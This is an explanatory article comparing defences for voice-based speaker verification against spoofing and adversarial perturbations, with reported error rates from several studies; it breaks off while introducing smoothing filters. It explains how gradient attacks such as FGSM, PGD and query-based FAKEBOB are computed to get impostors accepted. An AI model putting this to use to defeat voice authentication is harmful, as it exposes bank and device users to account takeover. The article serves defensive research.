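# Defending speaker verification against spoofing and adversarial perturbations: filters, classifiers and adversarial training compared

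## What does a speaker verification system decide, and how can it be fooled?

Speaker verification checks from a voice recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A user enrols once by recording some speech. Each time someone later claims that identity, a speaker verification system (a verifier) compares a new test recording with the enrolled one and accepts or rejects the claim. Smartphones, banking systems and internet-connected devices use verifiers to control access, as Wu, Li and colleagues noted in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021).

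Attackers can fool a speaker verifier in two broad ways. In spoofing, the attacker impersonates the victim by playing back a recording of them or cloning their voice. In an adversarial perturbation attack, the attacker makes a small change to a recording, computed to shift the verifier's output. Researchers have proposed defences that retrain the verifier, clean its input or reject suspicious recordings. Comparing these defences requires knowing what the verifier computes and how evaluators count its mistakes.

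### From a recording to a decision

A caller phones a bank, claims to be a certain customer and speaks for three seconds. At the usual 16,000 samples per second, the recording is a list of 48,000 numbers. Comparing this recording with the customer's enrolled one is called a trial. It is a target trial if the caller is the customer and a non-target trial if the caller is somebody else.

The verifier first turns the waveform into features. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, so three seconds of speech give about 300 windows. For each window it measures the energy in a series of frequency bands and takes the logarithm, which gives filterbank features. Some verifiers then transform these values into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques,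 Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) used 80 MFCCs per window, or about 24,000 numbers for the bank caller's three seconds of speech.

A neural network then reduces this grid to a single vector, the speaker embedding, whose length is the same however long the caller spoke. The early layers process the windows, and a pooling layer computes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs over time. Another layer compresses these statistics into the embedding, which has 192 numbers in the network of Desplanques and colleagues. Developers train the network to pick the right speaker from several thousand people, then remove the layer that names the speaker so that the network outputs the embedding. Two recordings of the same person should yield embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, even if that person was not in the training data.

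The score measures how close the directions are. For embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$ the most common choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Some systems use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) instead, a statistical model that developers fit to embeddings of known speakers. Either way, the verifier accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

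### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can accept an impostor or reject the rightful user. The false acceptance rate is the share of non-target trials it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of target trials it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten target trials, which score 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.31, and ten non-target trials, which score 0.49, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.05.

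| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20% (0.49 and 0.38 pass) | 10% (0.31 fails) |
| 0.45 | 10% (0.49 passes) | 10% (0.31 fails) |
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% (0.47 and 0.31 fail) |

At a threshold of 0.45, both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Nearly every study reports the EER because it summarizes a verifier's performance in one number, without requiring a judgment about which kind of error is worse.

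Operators have to decide which mistake is worse, so *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) reports a detection cost as well as the equal error rate. This measure treats the two mistakes as equally serious but assumes that only 1% of claims come from the rightful speaker, so the false acceptance rate counts 99 times as much as the false rejection rate. A bank that minimized this cost would set its threshold well above the one at which the two error rates are equal.

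### The verifiers and the recordings in the experiments

Three families of embedding network recur in the research on defences. The x-vector network slides one-dimensional filters along the time axis, and in the original version each window-level output depends on only 15 neighbouring windows. The r-vector, which Zeinali, Wang and colleagues named in *BUT System Description to VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2019* (2019), comes from a ResNet, a design from image recognition. The ResNet treats the feature grid as a picture, with filters that span both time and frequency. ECAPA-TDNN builds on the x-vector network by rescaling each internal channel according to a summary of the whole recording, collecting features from several depths of the network, and giving each channel its own weighting of the moments in the speech when it averages over time.

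Desplanques and colleagues trained versions of all three on the same data. The embedding lengths below come from Zeinali and colleagues for the x-vector and r-vector, and from Desplanques and colleagues for ECAPA-TDNN.

| Verifier | Filters | Embedding length | EER on clean VoxCeleb1 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector (extended version) | along time | 512 | 1.49%; larger model 1.26% |
| r-vector (ResNet34) | across time and frequency | 256 | 1.19% |
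| ECAPA-TDNN | along time, with recording-wide rescaling | 192 | 1.01%; larger model 0.87% |

The recordings come from VoxCeleb, two collections of celebrity speech cut from YouTube videos, with background chatter, laughter and poor microphone quality. VoxCeleb1 has 153,516 utterances by 1,251 speakers. Nagrani and colleagues set aside the 40 speakers whose names begin with E for verification tests. VoxCeleb2, which Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman introduced in *VoxCeleb2* (2018), has about 1.13 million utterances by 6,112 speakers, and its development part shares no speakers with VoxCeleb1. Researchers can train a network on that part and test it on VoxCeleb1 without any test speaker appearing in the training data.

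Accuracy on clean trials (those whose test recording has not been attacked, which many papers call "genuine") has improved quickly. Nagrani and colleagues' best system had an EER of 7.8% in 2017. Chung and colleagues reached 3.95% in 2018, and Desplanques and colleagues reached 0.87% in 2020. Studies of defences sometimes use less accurate verifiers. Wu and colleagues' r-vector system, trained on VoxCeleb1 alone, had an EER of 8.87% on the clean trials of their main experiments. An error rate measured under attack or with a filter means little without the same verifier's clean error rate for comparison.

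### Imitating a voice and exploiting a model

In *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, Das, Tian and colleagues (2020) distinguished spoofing from adversarial attacks by what the attacker optimises. They classed mimicry, replay, voice conversion (making one person's speech sound like another's) and speech synthesis from text as attacks that make no direct use of the target system. Engineers built voice conversion and synthesis to convince human listeners, and loudspeakers to reproduce sound faithfully, so their ability to fool a verifier is a by-product. Mimicry is the least reliable of these methods because impersonators exaggerate accent, rhythm and word choice, while verifiers depend more on fine spectral detail. Replayed speech carries the victim's own vocal traits and is a serious threat to any unprotected system.

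An adversarial perturbation exploits the particular way the verifier's network maps sound to embeddings. The attacker takes a recording, often of their own voice, and changes it slightly so that its embedding moves towards the victim's. The change need not make the voice any more like the victim's, and a person listening to the result still hears the attacker.

Because of this difference, a defence against one attack may not stop the other. A spoofing detector, which the literature calls a countermeasure, is a classifier that separates live human speech from replayed or artificial speech. It may miss a perturbed recording, which may well be live human speech with a faint disturbance added. A filter that removes the disturbance won't stop a good clone, because the clone's likeness to the victim is in the voice itself.

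Some attacks do both, such as a voice conversion system described by Das and colleagues, which its developers trained using a verifier's scores as feedback. The feedback made the attack only slightly more effective, raising the verifier's EER from 29.25% with ordinary conversion to 30.73%.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Wu and colleagues wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let $g$ be the embedding network, $S$ the scoring function, $X_i$ the enrolled recording and $X_j$ the test recording. The attacker looks for the perturbation

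$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; k \cdot S\big(g(X_i),\, g(X_j + \delta)\big).$$

The factor $k$ is +1 for a non-target trial, where the attacker wants a higher score so that the verifier accepts an impostor. It is −1 for a target trial, where the attacker wants a lower score so that the verifier rejects the rightful user. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. With the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), no single input value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With the Euclidean norm ($p=2$), the limit applies to the perturbation as a whole.

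The usual tool is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Developers use gradients in training to find out how to adjust the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and finds out, for each value of the input, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step on this information:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot k \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{X_j} S(g(X_i), g(X_j))\big).$$

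Every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attacker. To a first approximation, the score shifts by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a three-second waveform, that sum has 48,000 terms, so tiny changes to individual values can add up to a large shift in the score.

The approximation holds only near the starting point, so a single long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several short steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result so that no value leaves the permitted range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop but moves the recording back to the nearest point within the bound after each step, and it also works with the Euclidean norm. A common variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps.

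Taking several steps makes an attack stronger. Wu and colleagues compared single-step FGSM with five-step BIM under the same perturbation bound. On their 1,000 main trials, FGSM raised the r-vector system's EER to 57.36% and BIM raised it to 66.23%. For the x-vector system, the EERs were 68.83% and 73.38%, but the attacks needed twice the bound to do comparable damage.

Their attacks changed the features, the grid of numbers that enters the network. An attacker who controls only a microphone or an audio file cannot set those numbers directly. Other experiments, including the most recent, perturb the waveform, which is closer to what an outsider could submit. A defence that works well against one kind of perturbation may not stop the other.

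### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the verifier's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and can either compute the perturbation on a substitute verifier, hoping it also fools the real one, or query the real system many times and estimate from its scores which changes help. Das and colleagues also describe grey-box attackers, who know, for instance, which features the system uses but lack its model.

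An attack built on a substitute model may work poorly against the target system. In one early experiment that Das and colleagues list, a black-box attack raised the EER of an i-vector system, an older statistical type of verifier, only from 7.20% to 8.83%.

Das and colleagues doubted that someone with full access to a system, known as a white-box attacker, would bother to craft perturbed recordings. The doubt is reasonable for a verifier that a company trains and keeps to itself, but weaker for one built on a public model, since an attacker can download the same weights. White-box tests are also useful even when the attack is unrealistic, because they show how badly a verifier can fail.

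An adaptive attacker knows the defence as well. If the operator has put a filter $P$ in front of the verifier, this attacker computes gradients through both and optimises the score of $P(X_j+\delta)$ instead of the score of $X_j+\delta$. A defence may look strong only because the attacker in the experiment didn't know about it, and adaptive attacks have broken several such defences. An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the defence, such as the type of filter but not its weights.

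### Error rates without a defence

The most recent measurements on undefended verifiers are in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (July 2026). Bai, Chen and colleagues drew 4,000 trials from the VoxCeleb1 test set, half target and half non-target, and perturbed the waveforms. Their ECAPA-TDNN verifier had an EER of 1.25% on clean trials. The table gives its EER after white-box attacks of increasing length.

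| Attack | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 26.70% | 69.35% | 81.20% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm | 33.75% | 75.75% | 81.50% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 27.90% | 70.60% | 80.60% |

A verifier that guessed at random would have an EER of 50%. An EER above 50% means that the attack has made impostors tend to score higher than the people they claim to be.

The jump between 10 and 50 steps is partly due to the step size. In the maximum-norm attacks, Bai and colleagues let each sample change by up to 30 units and moved it by one unit per step, so ten steps could use at most a third of the allowance. If the samples are 16-bit integers, as the size of these settings suggests, 30 units is about a thousandth of full scale.

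The perturbations were faint. The average signal-to-noise ratio in the white-box attacks was always above 30 decibels, so the speech had more than 1,000 times the power of the perturbation.

Better accuracy on clean speech gave little protection. Bai and colleagues attacked four verifiers with clean EERs from 1.25% down to 0.20%, and after 200 attack steps most of their EERs were around 80%. The verifier with the 0.20% EER had 50.2 million parameters, about eight times as many as the ECAPA-TDNN, and its training data came from a different collection of speech.

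Bai and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only send queries to the verifier, using FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the scores the verifier returns. With at most 150 iterations, FAKEBOB got an impostor accepted as the intended victim in 76.60% of attempts. It needed a stronger perturbation than the white-box attacks, whose signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 decibels. FAKEBOB's average was 24.95 decibels, which means the speech had roughly 310 times as much power as the perturbation.

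### Attacked trials at a fixed threshold

The 76.60% and the 69.35% measure different things. Bai and colleagues counted how often FAKEBOB succeeded at a fixed threshold, as in a working system. For the white-box attacks, they computed an EER on the attacked trials, which requires finding a new threshold where the two error rates on those trials are equal. Operators instead set the threshold beforehand, on clean speech, and keep it during an attack.

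The ten target and ten non-target scores above show how much the two measures can differ. If the operator fixes the threshold at 0.45 and an attacker raises every non-target score by 0.30, six of the ten impostors pass, a false acceptance rate of 60%. The target scores don't change, so one of the ten rightful users is still rejected. An evaluator who recomputes the EER moves the threshold up to about 0.575, where three impostors pass and three rightful users are rejected, and reports 30%, half the rate at which impostors pass at the operator's threshold.

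If the attacker also lowers every target score by 0.30, the EER becomes 70% at a threshold of 0.41. At the operator's threshold, the false acceptance rate is still 60% and the false rejection rate is 80%.

Wu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real systems. They fixed the threshold at the equal-error point of the clean trials and then ran the BIM attack.

| Verifier under BIM attack | EER on attacked trials | False acceptance rate at fixed threshold | False rejection rate at fixed threshold |
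|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector | 66.23% | 72.30% | 64.29% |
| x-vector | 73.38% | 67.29% | 82.25% |

The x-vector system had a higher equal error rate (EER), but the r-vector system accepted more impostors at the fixed threshold. A bank worried about impostors would therefore consider the r-vector system worse.

Even these rates apply only to a service in which every caller is an attacker. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested an equal mix of attacked and clean trials, on which the undefended r-vector system falsely accepted 40.52% of impostors and falsely rejected 36.58% of rightful users. The proportion of attacks matters when judging any defence that makes the system work less well for honest users, since attacks presumably make up far less than half of real traffic. For a defence that flags attacked recordings, they also counted attacked target trials as ones the system should reject,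 because it should refuse every perturbed recording.

Many studies report only the EER, without errors at a fixed threshold. Das and colleagues judged in 2020 that results from separate studies could not be compared because the studies differed in attacks, systems, data and metrics. Comparisons are more reliable within one study, on the same verifier and under the same attack.

### Where a defence can act

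In their 2023 overview, *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification*, Wu, Kang and colleagues sorted defences against adversarial perturbations into three groups by where they intervene.

- Model enhancement changes the verifier during training so that effective perturbations become harder to find. The main method is adversarial training, in which developers generate perturbed examples as they go and train the network on them.
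- Purification puts a filter in front of the verifier. The filter alters every input, attacked or not, in order to remove a perturbation or drown it in other noise, and the verifier then scores the result as usual.
- Detection adds a component that flags perturbed recordings so that the system can refuse them. Some attack detectors are classifiers that developers train on known attacks. Others need no examples of attacks and look for some irregularity, such as a score that moves a long way when the recording passes through a filter.

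The groups can overlap or be combined. A filter can also serve as a detector if the operator compares the scores before and after filtering, and a strengthened verifier can usually work behind a filter or a detector.

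## Can training on attacked speech make the verifier itself robust?

Adversarial training trains the verifier on perturbed speech, changing its weights but not its architecture. If this works, an attacker needs a larger and more audible perturbation to change the score by the same amount. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021, and most of it concerns speaker identification, where the network selects the speaker from a fixed list, rather than verification.

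### The objective and one training step

When developers train a network to name speakers, the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct one (the cross-entropy). At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has raised it as far as the perturbation bound allows:

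$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a recording and $y$ is its speaker. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem with the loss in place of the verification score, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution with FGSM or PGD.

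Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure line by line in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*. With their settings, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of recordings with their speaker labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and perturb every waveform with ten PGD steps that raise the loss, computing a fresh gradient for each step. A step moves each sample by 0.0004, and no sample may end up more than 0.002 from its original value.
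3. Hold the perturbed recordings $\tilde{x}$ fixed, compute the loss on them and on the clean recordings, and update the weights to reduce both.

Each training update changes the network slightly, so the developers have to compute new perturbations for the next batch. Perturbed recordings prepared in advance would exploit weaknesses that the network may no longer have after the first few updates.

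The loss in the last step is a weighted sum,

$$(1-w)\,L(x,y,\theta) + w\,L(\tilde{x},y,\theta),$$

and the usual choice is to count clean and perturbed speech equally ($w = 0.5$). Without the clean term, the network could become accurate on attacked speech and poor on the ordinary speech that makes up most of a verifier's work.

The inner attack makes training slow. Ordinary training passes each recording forwards and backwards through the network once per update. Ten-step PGD adds ten more of these passes for each recording it perturbs, for a total of eleven, while FGSM adds one. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found more than ten steps impractical, even though their network had only 219,000 parameters. The largest verifier that Bai and colleagues attacked in 2026 has about 230 times as many parameters.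 In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) named training time as an obstacle for very large x-vector networks.

### How much accuracy training recovered for 251 known speakers

Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of clean English speech by 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded readings. They trained a small convolutional network to identify the speaker, using 90% of each speaker's utterances for training and the other 10% for testing. An attack succeeded if the network chose any wrong speaker.

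Jati and colleagues attacked the waveform with FGSM, 100-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the maximum-norm attacks, no sample could change by more than 0.002, roughly twice the limit in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The FGSM and PGD perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which they ran in maximum-norm and Euclidean versions, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a wrong speaker score higher than the right one.

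They compared three ways of training a more robust network: adversarial training with FGSM, adversarial training with ten-step PGD, and adversarial Lipschitz regularisation. The last penalises the network whenever a small change in the input changes the output by more than a set multiple of that change. The table gives the share of recordings for which each network identified the right speaker, averaged over ten runs.

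| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Lipschitz regularisation | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| FGSM | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini–Wagner, maximum norm | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean norm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowered accuracy on clean speech by two percentage points but raised it from 0% to 43% under the 100-step PGD attack. The trained network still misidentified the speaker more often than not, but it recovered a good deal of information from the attacked speech, since guessing among 251 speakers would give 0.4% accuracy.

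FGSM training lowered accuracy on clean speech by 12 points and left the network slightly worse than the undefended one even against FGSM. FGSM's single step is evidently too crude an approximation of the inner maximisation. Lipschitz regularisation improved clean accuracy, which Jati and colleagues tentatively attribute to less overfitting, but it gave no protection against PGD. It also took 2,500 passes through the training data, compared with 30 for the other methods.

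Training on 10-step attacks also gave some protection against longer ones. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was about 48% under a 10-step attack, 45% under 20 steps and 43% under 100. Jati and colleagues suggested that further steps add little because 20 to 30 already move the recording to the edge of the permitted range.

Random noise is a poor substitute for computed perturbations in training, though it takes almost no computation to generate. When Jati and colleagues added white noise of the same strength to the training data, clean accuracy rose by one point, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. A rough calculation shows why. If all 48,000 samples of a three-second recording had gradients of equal size, a computed perturbation would add up 48,000 contributions in the same direction. The contributions of random noise differ in sign and mostly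 cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{48{,}000}$, or 219. Training on such noise therefore gives the network almost no exposure to the directions an attacker would choose.

### More varied perturbations

A network trained on one kind of perturbation may still have weaknesses that this kind doesn't expose. Pal and colleagues therefore changed only the loss that the inner attack maximises. Their method, hybrid adversarial training, adds three terms to that loss.

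- Cross-entropy pushes a recording towards the boundary with another speaker.
- Feature scattering compares the network's outputs for a whole batch before and after the perturbation. It computes the cheapest way of matching the clean outputs with the perturbed ones, where the cost of a match is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and it makes this total cost as large as possible. It needs no speaker labels.
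- The margin term, which comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, rises as the strongest wrong speaker catches up with the right one.

Feature scattering also addresses what the paper calls label leaking. A perturbation computed from the speaker label can contain information about that label, so the network can learn to identify the speaker from the perturbation instead of the speech.

The experiment used the same 251 speakers, a similar eight-layer network and the same bound of 0.002. Here the Carlini–Wagner attack also stayed within that bound.

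| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% |
| PGD | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% |
| Feature scattering alone | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% |

Hybrid training scored 3.29 points higher than plain PGD training against the 40-step PGD attack and 3.18 points higher against Carlini–Wagner, with slightly better accuracy on clean speech. Feature scattering was the weakest of the three terms on its own, but pairing it with cross-entropy gave the best two-term result against a ten-step PGD attack, and pairing it with the margin term gave the best two-term result against a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack.

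The difference between the two papers is much larger. Under a ten-step PGD attack, Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained network identified the right speaker in about 48% of recordings, and Pal and colleagues' in 78.22%. The method, speakers and bound were the same, but Jati and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data, while Pal and colleagues trained for 200 with a different optimiser and a falling learning rate. Neither paper isolates the cause, but the training schedule probably mattered far more than the extra loss terms.

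Figures this high are a reason to check whether the attack was working properly. Some defences only make the gradient useless, so gradient-based attacks fail even though effective perturbations still exist. Pal and colleagues looked for signs of this gradient masking and found none. Attacks with many steps did more damage than single-step FGSM, accuracy approached zero when the perturbations were very large, and attacks computed on other networks did less damage than white-box attacks.

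Adversarial training did best in these experiments against perturbations computed on an undefended network. Jati and colleagues had shown that such perturbations transfer well between undefended networks, with PGD perturbations computed on a larger network cutting the small network's accuracy from 98% to 8%. When Pal and colleagues computed 40-step PGD perturbations on their undefended network and applied them to the hybrid-trained one, its accuracy was 97.58%, almost exactly the same as on clean speech. An attacker who has only an ordinary substitute model would therefore gain little by using it to compute perturbations. Neither team tested an attacker who estimates gradients by querying the defended system.

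### Speakers the network has never heard

A network that identifies which of 251 speakers is talking is trained and used on the same 251 people, so adversarial training can push perturbed recordings away from the boundaries an attacker will later try to cross. But a verifier compares the embeddings of people who were not in the training data. Adversarial training may keep the embeddings of several thousand known voices stable under attack without making a new customer's embedding equally stable.

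The two tasks also define errors differently. Identification is correct if the right speaker scores higher than all the others, by any margin. Verification uses a fixed threshold, and a moderate shift in the embedding can be enough to push the score across it. However, impersonating a particular victim is harder than causing any misidentification. Jati and colleagues' 43% therefore can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

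Joshi and colleagues attacked undefended networks for speaker identification and verification. With a perturbation bound of only 0.0001, BIM left identification accuracy above 80% but raised a verifier's EER from 2.20% to 48.89%. The identification test used LibriSpeech and the verification test used VoxCeleb, so the task doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, robustness in identification doesn't guarantee robustness in verification.

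Pal and colleagues left verification for later work, as did Jati and colleagues. One reason for the gap is the amount of computation required. An identification attack needs one perturbation per test recording, while a verification attack needs a new one for every enrolled recording that the test recording is compared with. Joshi and colleagues cited this extra computation when they tested only their best filters on verification, so they did not test their adversarially trained networks on that task.

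One early experiment did concern verification. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regularization for end-to-end robust speaker verification*, kept the ordinary training loss and added an adversarial term to it:

$$L(x,y,\theta) + \lambda\, R(x,y,\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. In one version, $R$ was the loss on an FGSM-perturbed recording. This is nearly the mixed loss of adversarial training in another notation. In the other version, called local distributional smoothness, $R$ measured how far the network's output could move when the input changed slightly. This version needs no labels, because it compares the network's output with its own output on the clean recording.

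On TIMIT, an older collection of read American English, the FGSM version reduced the EER on attacked speech by 30.11% in relative terms, and the smoothness version reduced it by 22.12%. If the EER under attack had been 50%, the larger reduction would have brought it to about 35%, still far too high for a bank. The EER on clean speech also fell, by 18.89% and 5.54% respectively. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, a 2022 survey, describes the improvement as slight. Jati and colleagues pointed out that Wang and colleagues used FGSM as their only attack algorithm and perturbed the features rather than the waveform. The experiment shows that an adversarial term can help a verifier generalise, but it provides little evidence about iterative attacks on audio.

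More recent evidence on unseen speakers comes from speech synthesis. Systems that imitate a voice from a short sample also rely on a speaker embedding network, and an attacker can perturb the sample so that its embedding matches a different speaker. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024) reports that adversarial training raised the share of attacks the system withstood from almost none to 90.35% for the weaker of two attack methods and 95.98% for the stronger.

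Adversarial training made the network less accurate on clean VoxCeleb1 verification trials. Its EER rose from 0.957% to 2.35% after training on the weaker attack and to 4.626%, nearly five times the original value, after training on PGD. The PGD result is worse than Chung and colleagues' from 2018, so that training erased more than six years of progress in accuracy. By comparison, the two-point loss on clean speech that Jati and colleagues found for known speakers was mild. However, the synthesis experiment doesn't give a verifier's error rates under attack, and a gentler training schedule might have reduced accuracy less.

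### When the attack differs from the one in training

The main objection to adversarial training is that the network learns to resist the attacks its developers chose, but an attacker can choose another. Joshi and colleagues tested this objection more widely than anyone before them. They trained a ResNet-type network on VoxCeleb2, adapted it to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers, and then trained it further on FGSM or PGD perturbations of various strengths. The test set had 1,283 recordings. The table shows some of their results, with the perturbation bound as a share of full scale.

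| Attack used in training | Clean | BIM, bound 0.001 | BIM, bound 0.01 | FGSM, bound 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 1.4% |
| PGD, bound 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 77.8% | 4.4% |
| PGD, bound 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 55.8% | 32.5% |
| FGSM, bound 0.01 | 71.9% | 55.5% | 30.6% | 95.8% | 33.1% |
| FGSM, random bound up to 0.01 | 89.1% | 77.0% | 24.5% | 89.5% | 32.3% |

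The method worked when the test attack matched the training attack. BIM is the same algorithm as maximum-norm PGD, and the network trained with a bound of 0.001 kept 90.3% accuracy against BIM at that bound. Bai and colleagues' recent attacks use perturbations of about this size. With a bound ten times larger, accuracy fell to 19.8%.

Training on stronger perturbations didn't solve the problem. At a training bound of 0.01, accuracy under the stronger BIM attack rose only to 39.2% and clean accuracy fell to 70.9%, a drop that Joshi and colleagues called unacceptable. Above 0.01, PGD training failed to converge. Drawing a new bound at random for each update reduced the drop in clean accuracy, most clearly with FGSM training, where clean accuracy was 89.1%.

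PGD training even made the network less accurate under FGSM, an attack it had resisted well. With an FGSM bound of 0.01, the undefended network identified the right speaker in 92.3% of recordings. After PGD training at the same bound, it did so in 55.8%, partly because it had become less accurate on all speech.

FGSM training with a bound of 0.1, strong enough to be plainly audible, gave the oddest result. The network correctly classified 96.1% of recordings attacked in the same way but only 46.4% of clean ones. Joshi and colleagues described this as overfitting to the attack. Label leaking would produce the same pattern, since a network that identifies the speaker from the perturbation can't do so on clean recordings.

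The Carlini–Wagner results are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues' best adversarially trained networks reached only about 33% accuracy against this attack, and Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained network reached 9% against the Euclidean version. Jati and colleagues thought this was probably because they had trained only on maximum-norm perturbations. But the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on its size. A more robust network may simply force it to make a larger change, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much larger. When Pal and colleagues limited the attack to the training bound, their PGD-trained network did about as well against it (75.34%) as against PGD (75.55%).

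Robustness also transfers better from strong attacks to weak ones than the other way round. In the speech synthesis experiment, the network trained on PGD withstood 98.44% of the weaker attacks, while the network trained on the weaker attack did much worse against PGD. The results are consistent with the idea that training on a strong attack protects against other algorithms that stay within the same perturbation bound, but that this protection drops quickly once an attacker exceeds it. A developer therefore has to guess how large a perturbation an attacker will use, and training for a larger one causes more errors on clean speech.

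### Using a retrained verifier

Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. The finished verifier has the same layers as an ordinary one and does the same amount of computation per recording, so callers wait no longer. The audio also reaches the network unaltered.

The reported robustness is also easier to trust than that of some other defences. The defence is in the trained network's weights, so an ordinary white-box attack on the network targets it directly.

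Operators can still add a filter or an attack detector, and the combination can improve accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) that combining a feature transformation with adversarial training raised accuracy by 13.62% over adversarial training alone. Developers can also use adversarial training on spoofing detectors, as Wu and colleagues noted in their 2023 overview.

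Retraining has practical drawbacks that a separate filter avoids. The operator needs the verifier's weights and suitable training data, which a bank that buys its verifier from a supplier may not have. Retraining also changes the embeddings the verifier produces, so new ones can't be compared with those on file. The operator must recompute every customer's enrolled embedding from the original recording or, if it kept only the embeddings, ask customers to enrol again.

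### Current verifiers and large pretrained models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to cover adversarial training of current verifiers. At least some recent research on defending them has developed separate components instead, such as Bai and colleagues' filter and the detector in *MDD* (2025). The heavy computation required for training and the loss of accuracy on clean speech may both have discouraged researchers.

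The closest recent work concerns large speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which are trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech and then adapted to particular tasks. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, from October 2026, examines how robust the large versions of all three are when recognising keywords, spoken commands, emotions and speakers. The speaker task is identification on VoxCeleb1, so how robust these models are with unseen speakers remains an open question too.

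Its scoring rule addresses the objection that attackers can switch methods. The evaluation runs several attacks on every recording, including two that take the defence into account and one that hides the perturbation where human hearing is less sensitive. A recording counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. Suppose one attack fools a model on three recordings out of ten and another fools it on three different ones. The model's accuracy is 70% against each attack alone but 40% under this rule, because an attacker who can try both succeeds on six recordings. Jati, Pal and Joshi and their colleagues all reported accuracy separately for each attack, so their figures are upper limits on their networks' accuracy against an attacker who can choose between those attacks.

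## Can a noise filter remove the perturbation?

An operator who can't retrain the verifier can still filter the audio before it reaches the verifier, and tools for removing faint noise from recordings have long existed. Simple smoothing weakens perturbations, but it also removes much of the information that identifies the speaker. Researchers therefore turned to filters trained on either examples of attacked speech or clean speech alone.

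### Mean, median and Gaussian smoothing

A mean filter replaces each value with the average of that value and its neighbours. A Gaussian filter also averages, but gives nearer neighbours more weight. A median filter sorts the values in a short window and keeps the middle one, so a single extreme value has no effect on the result.

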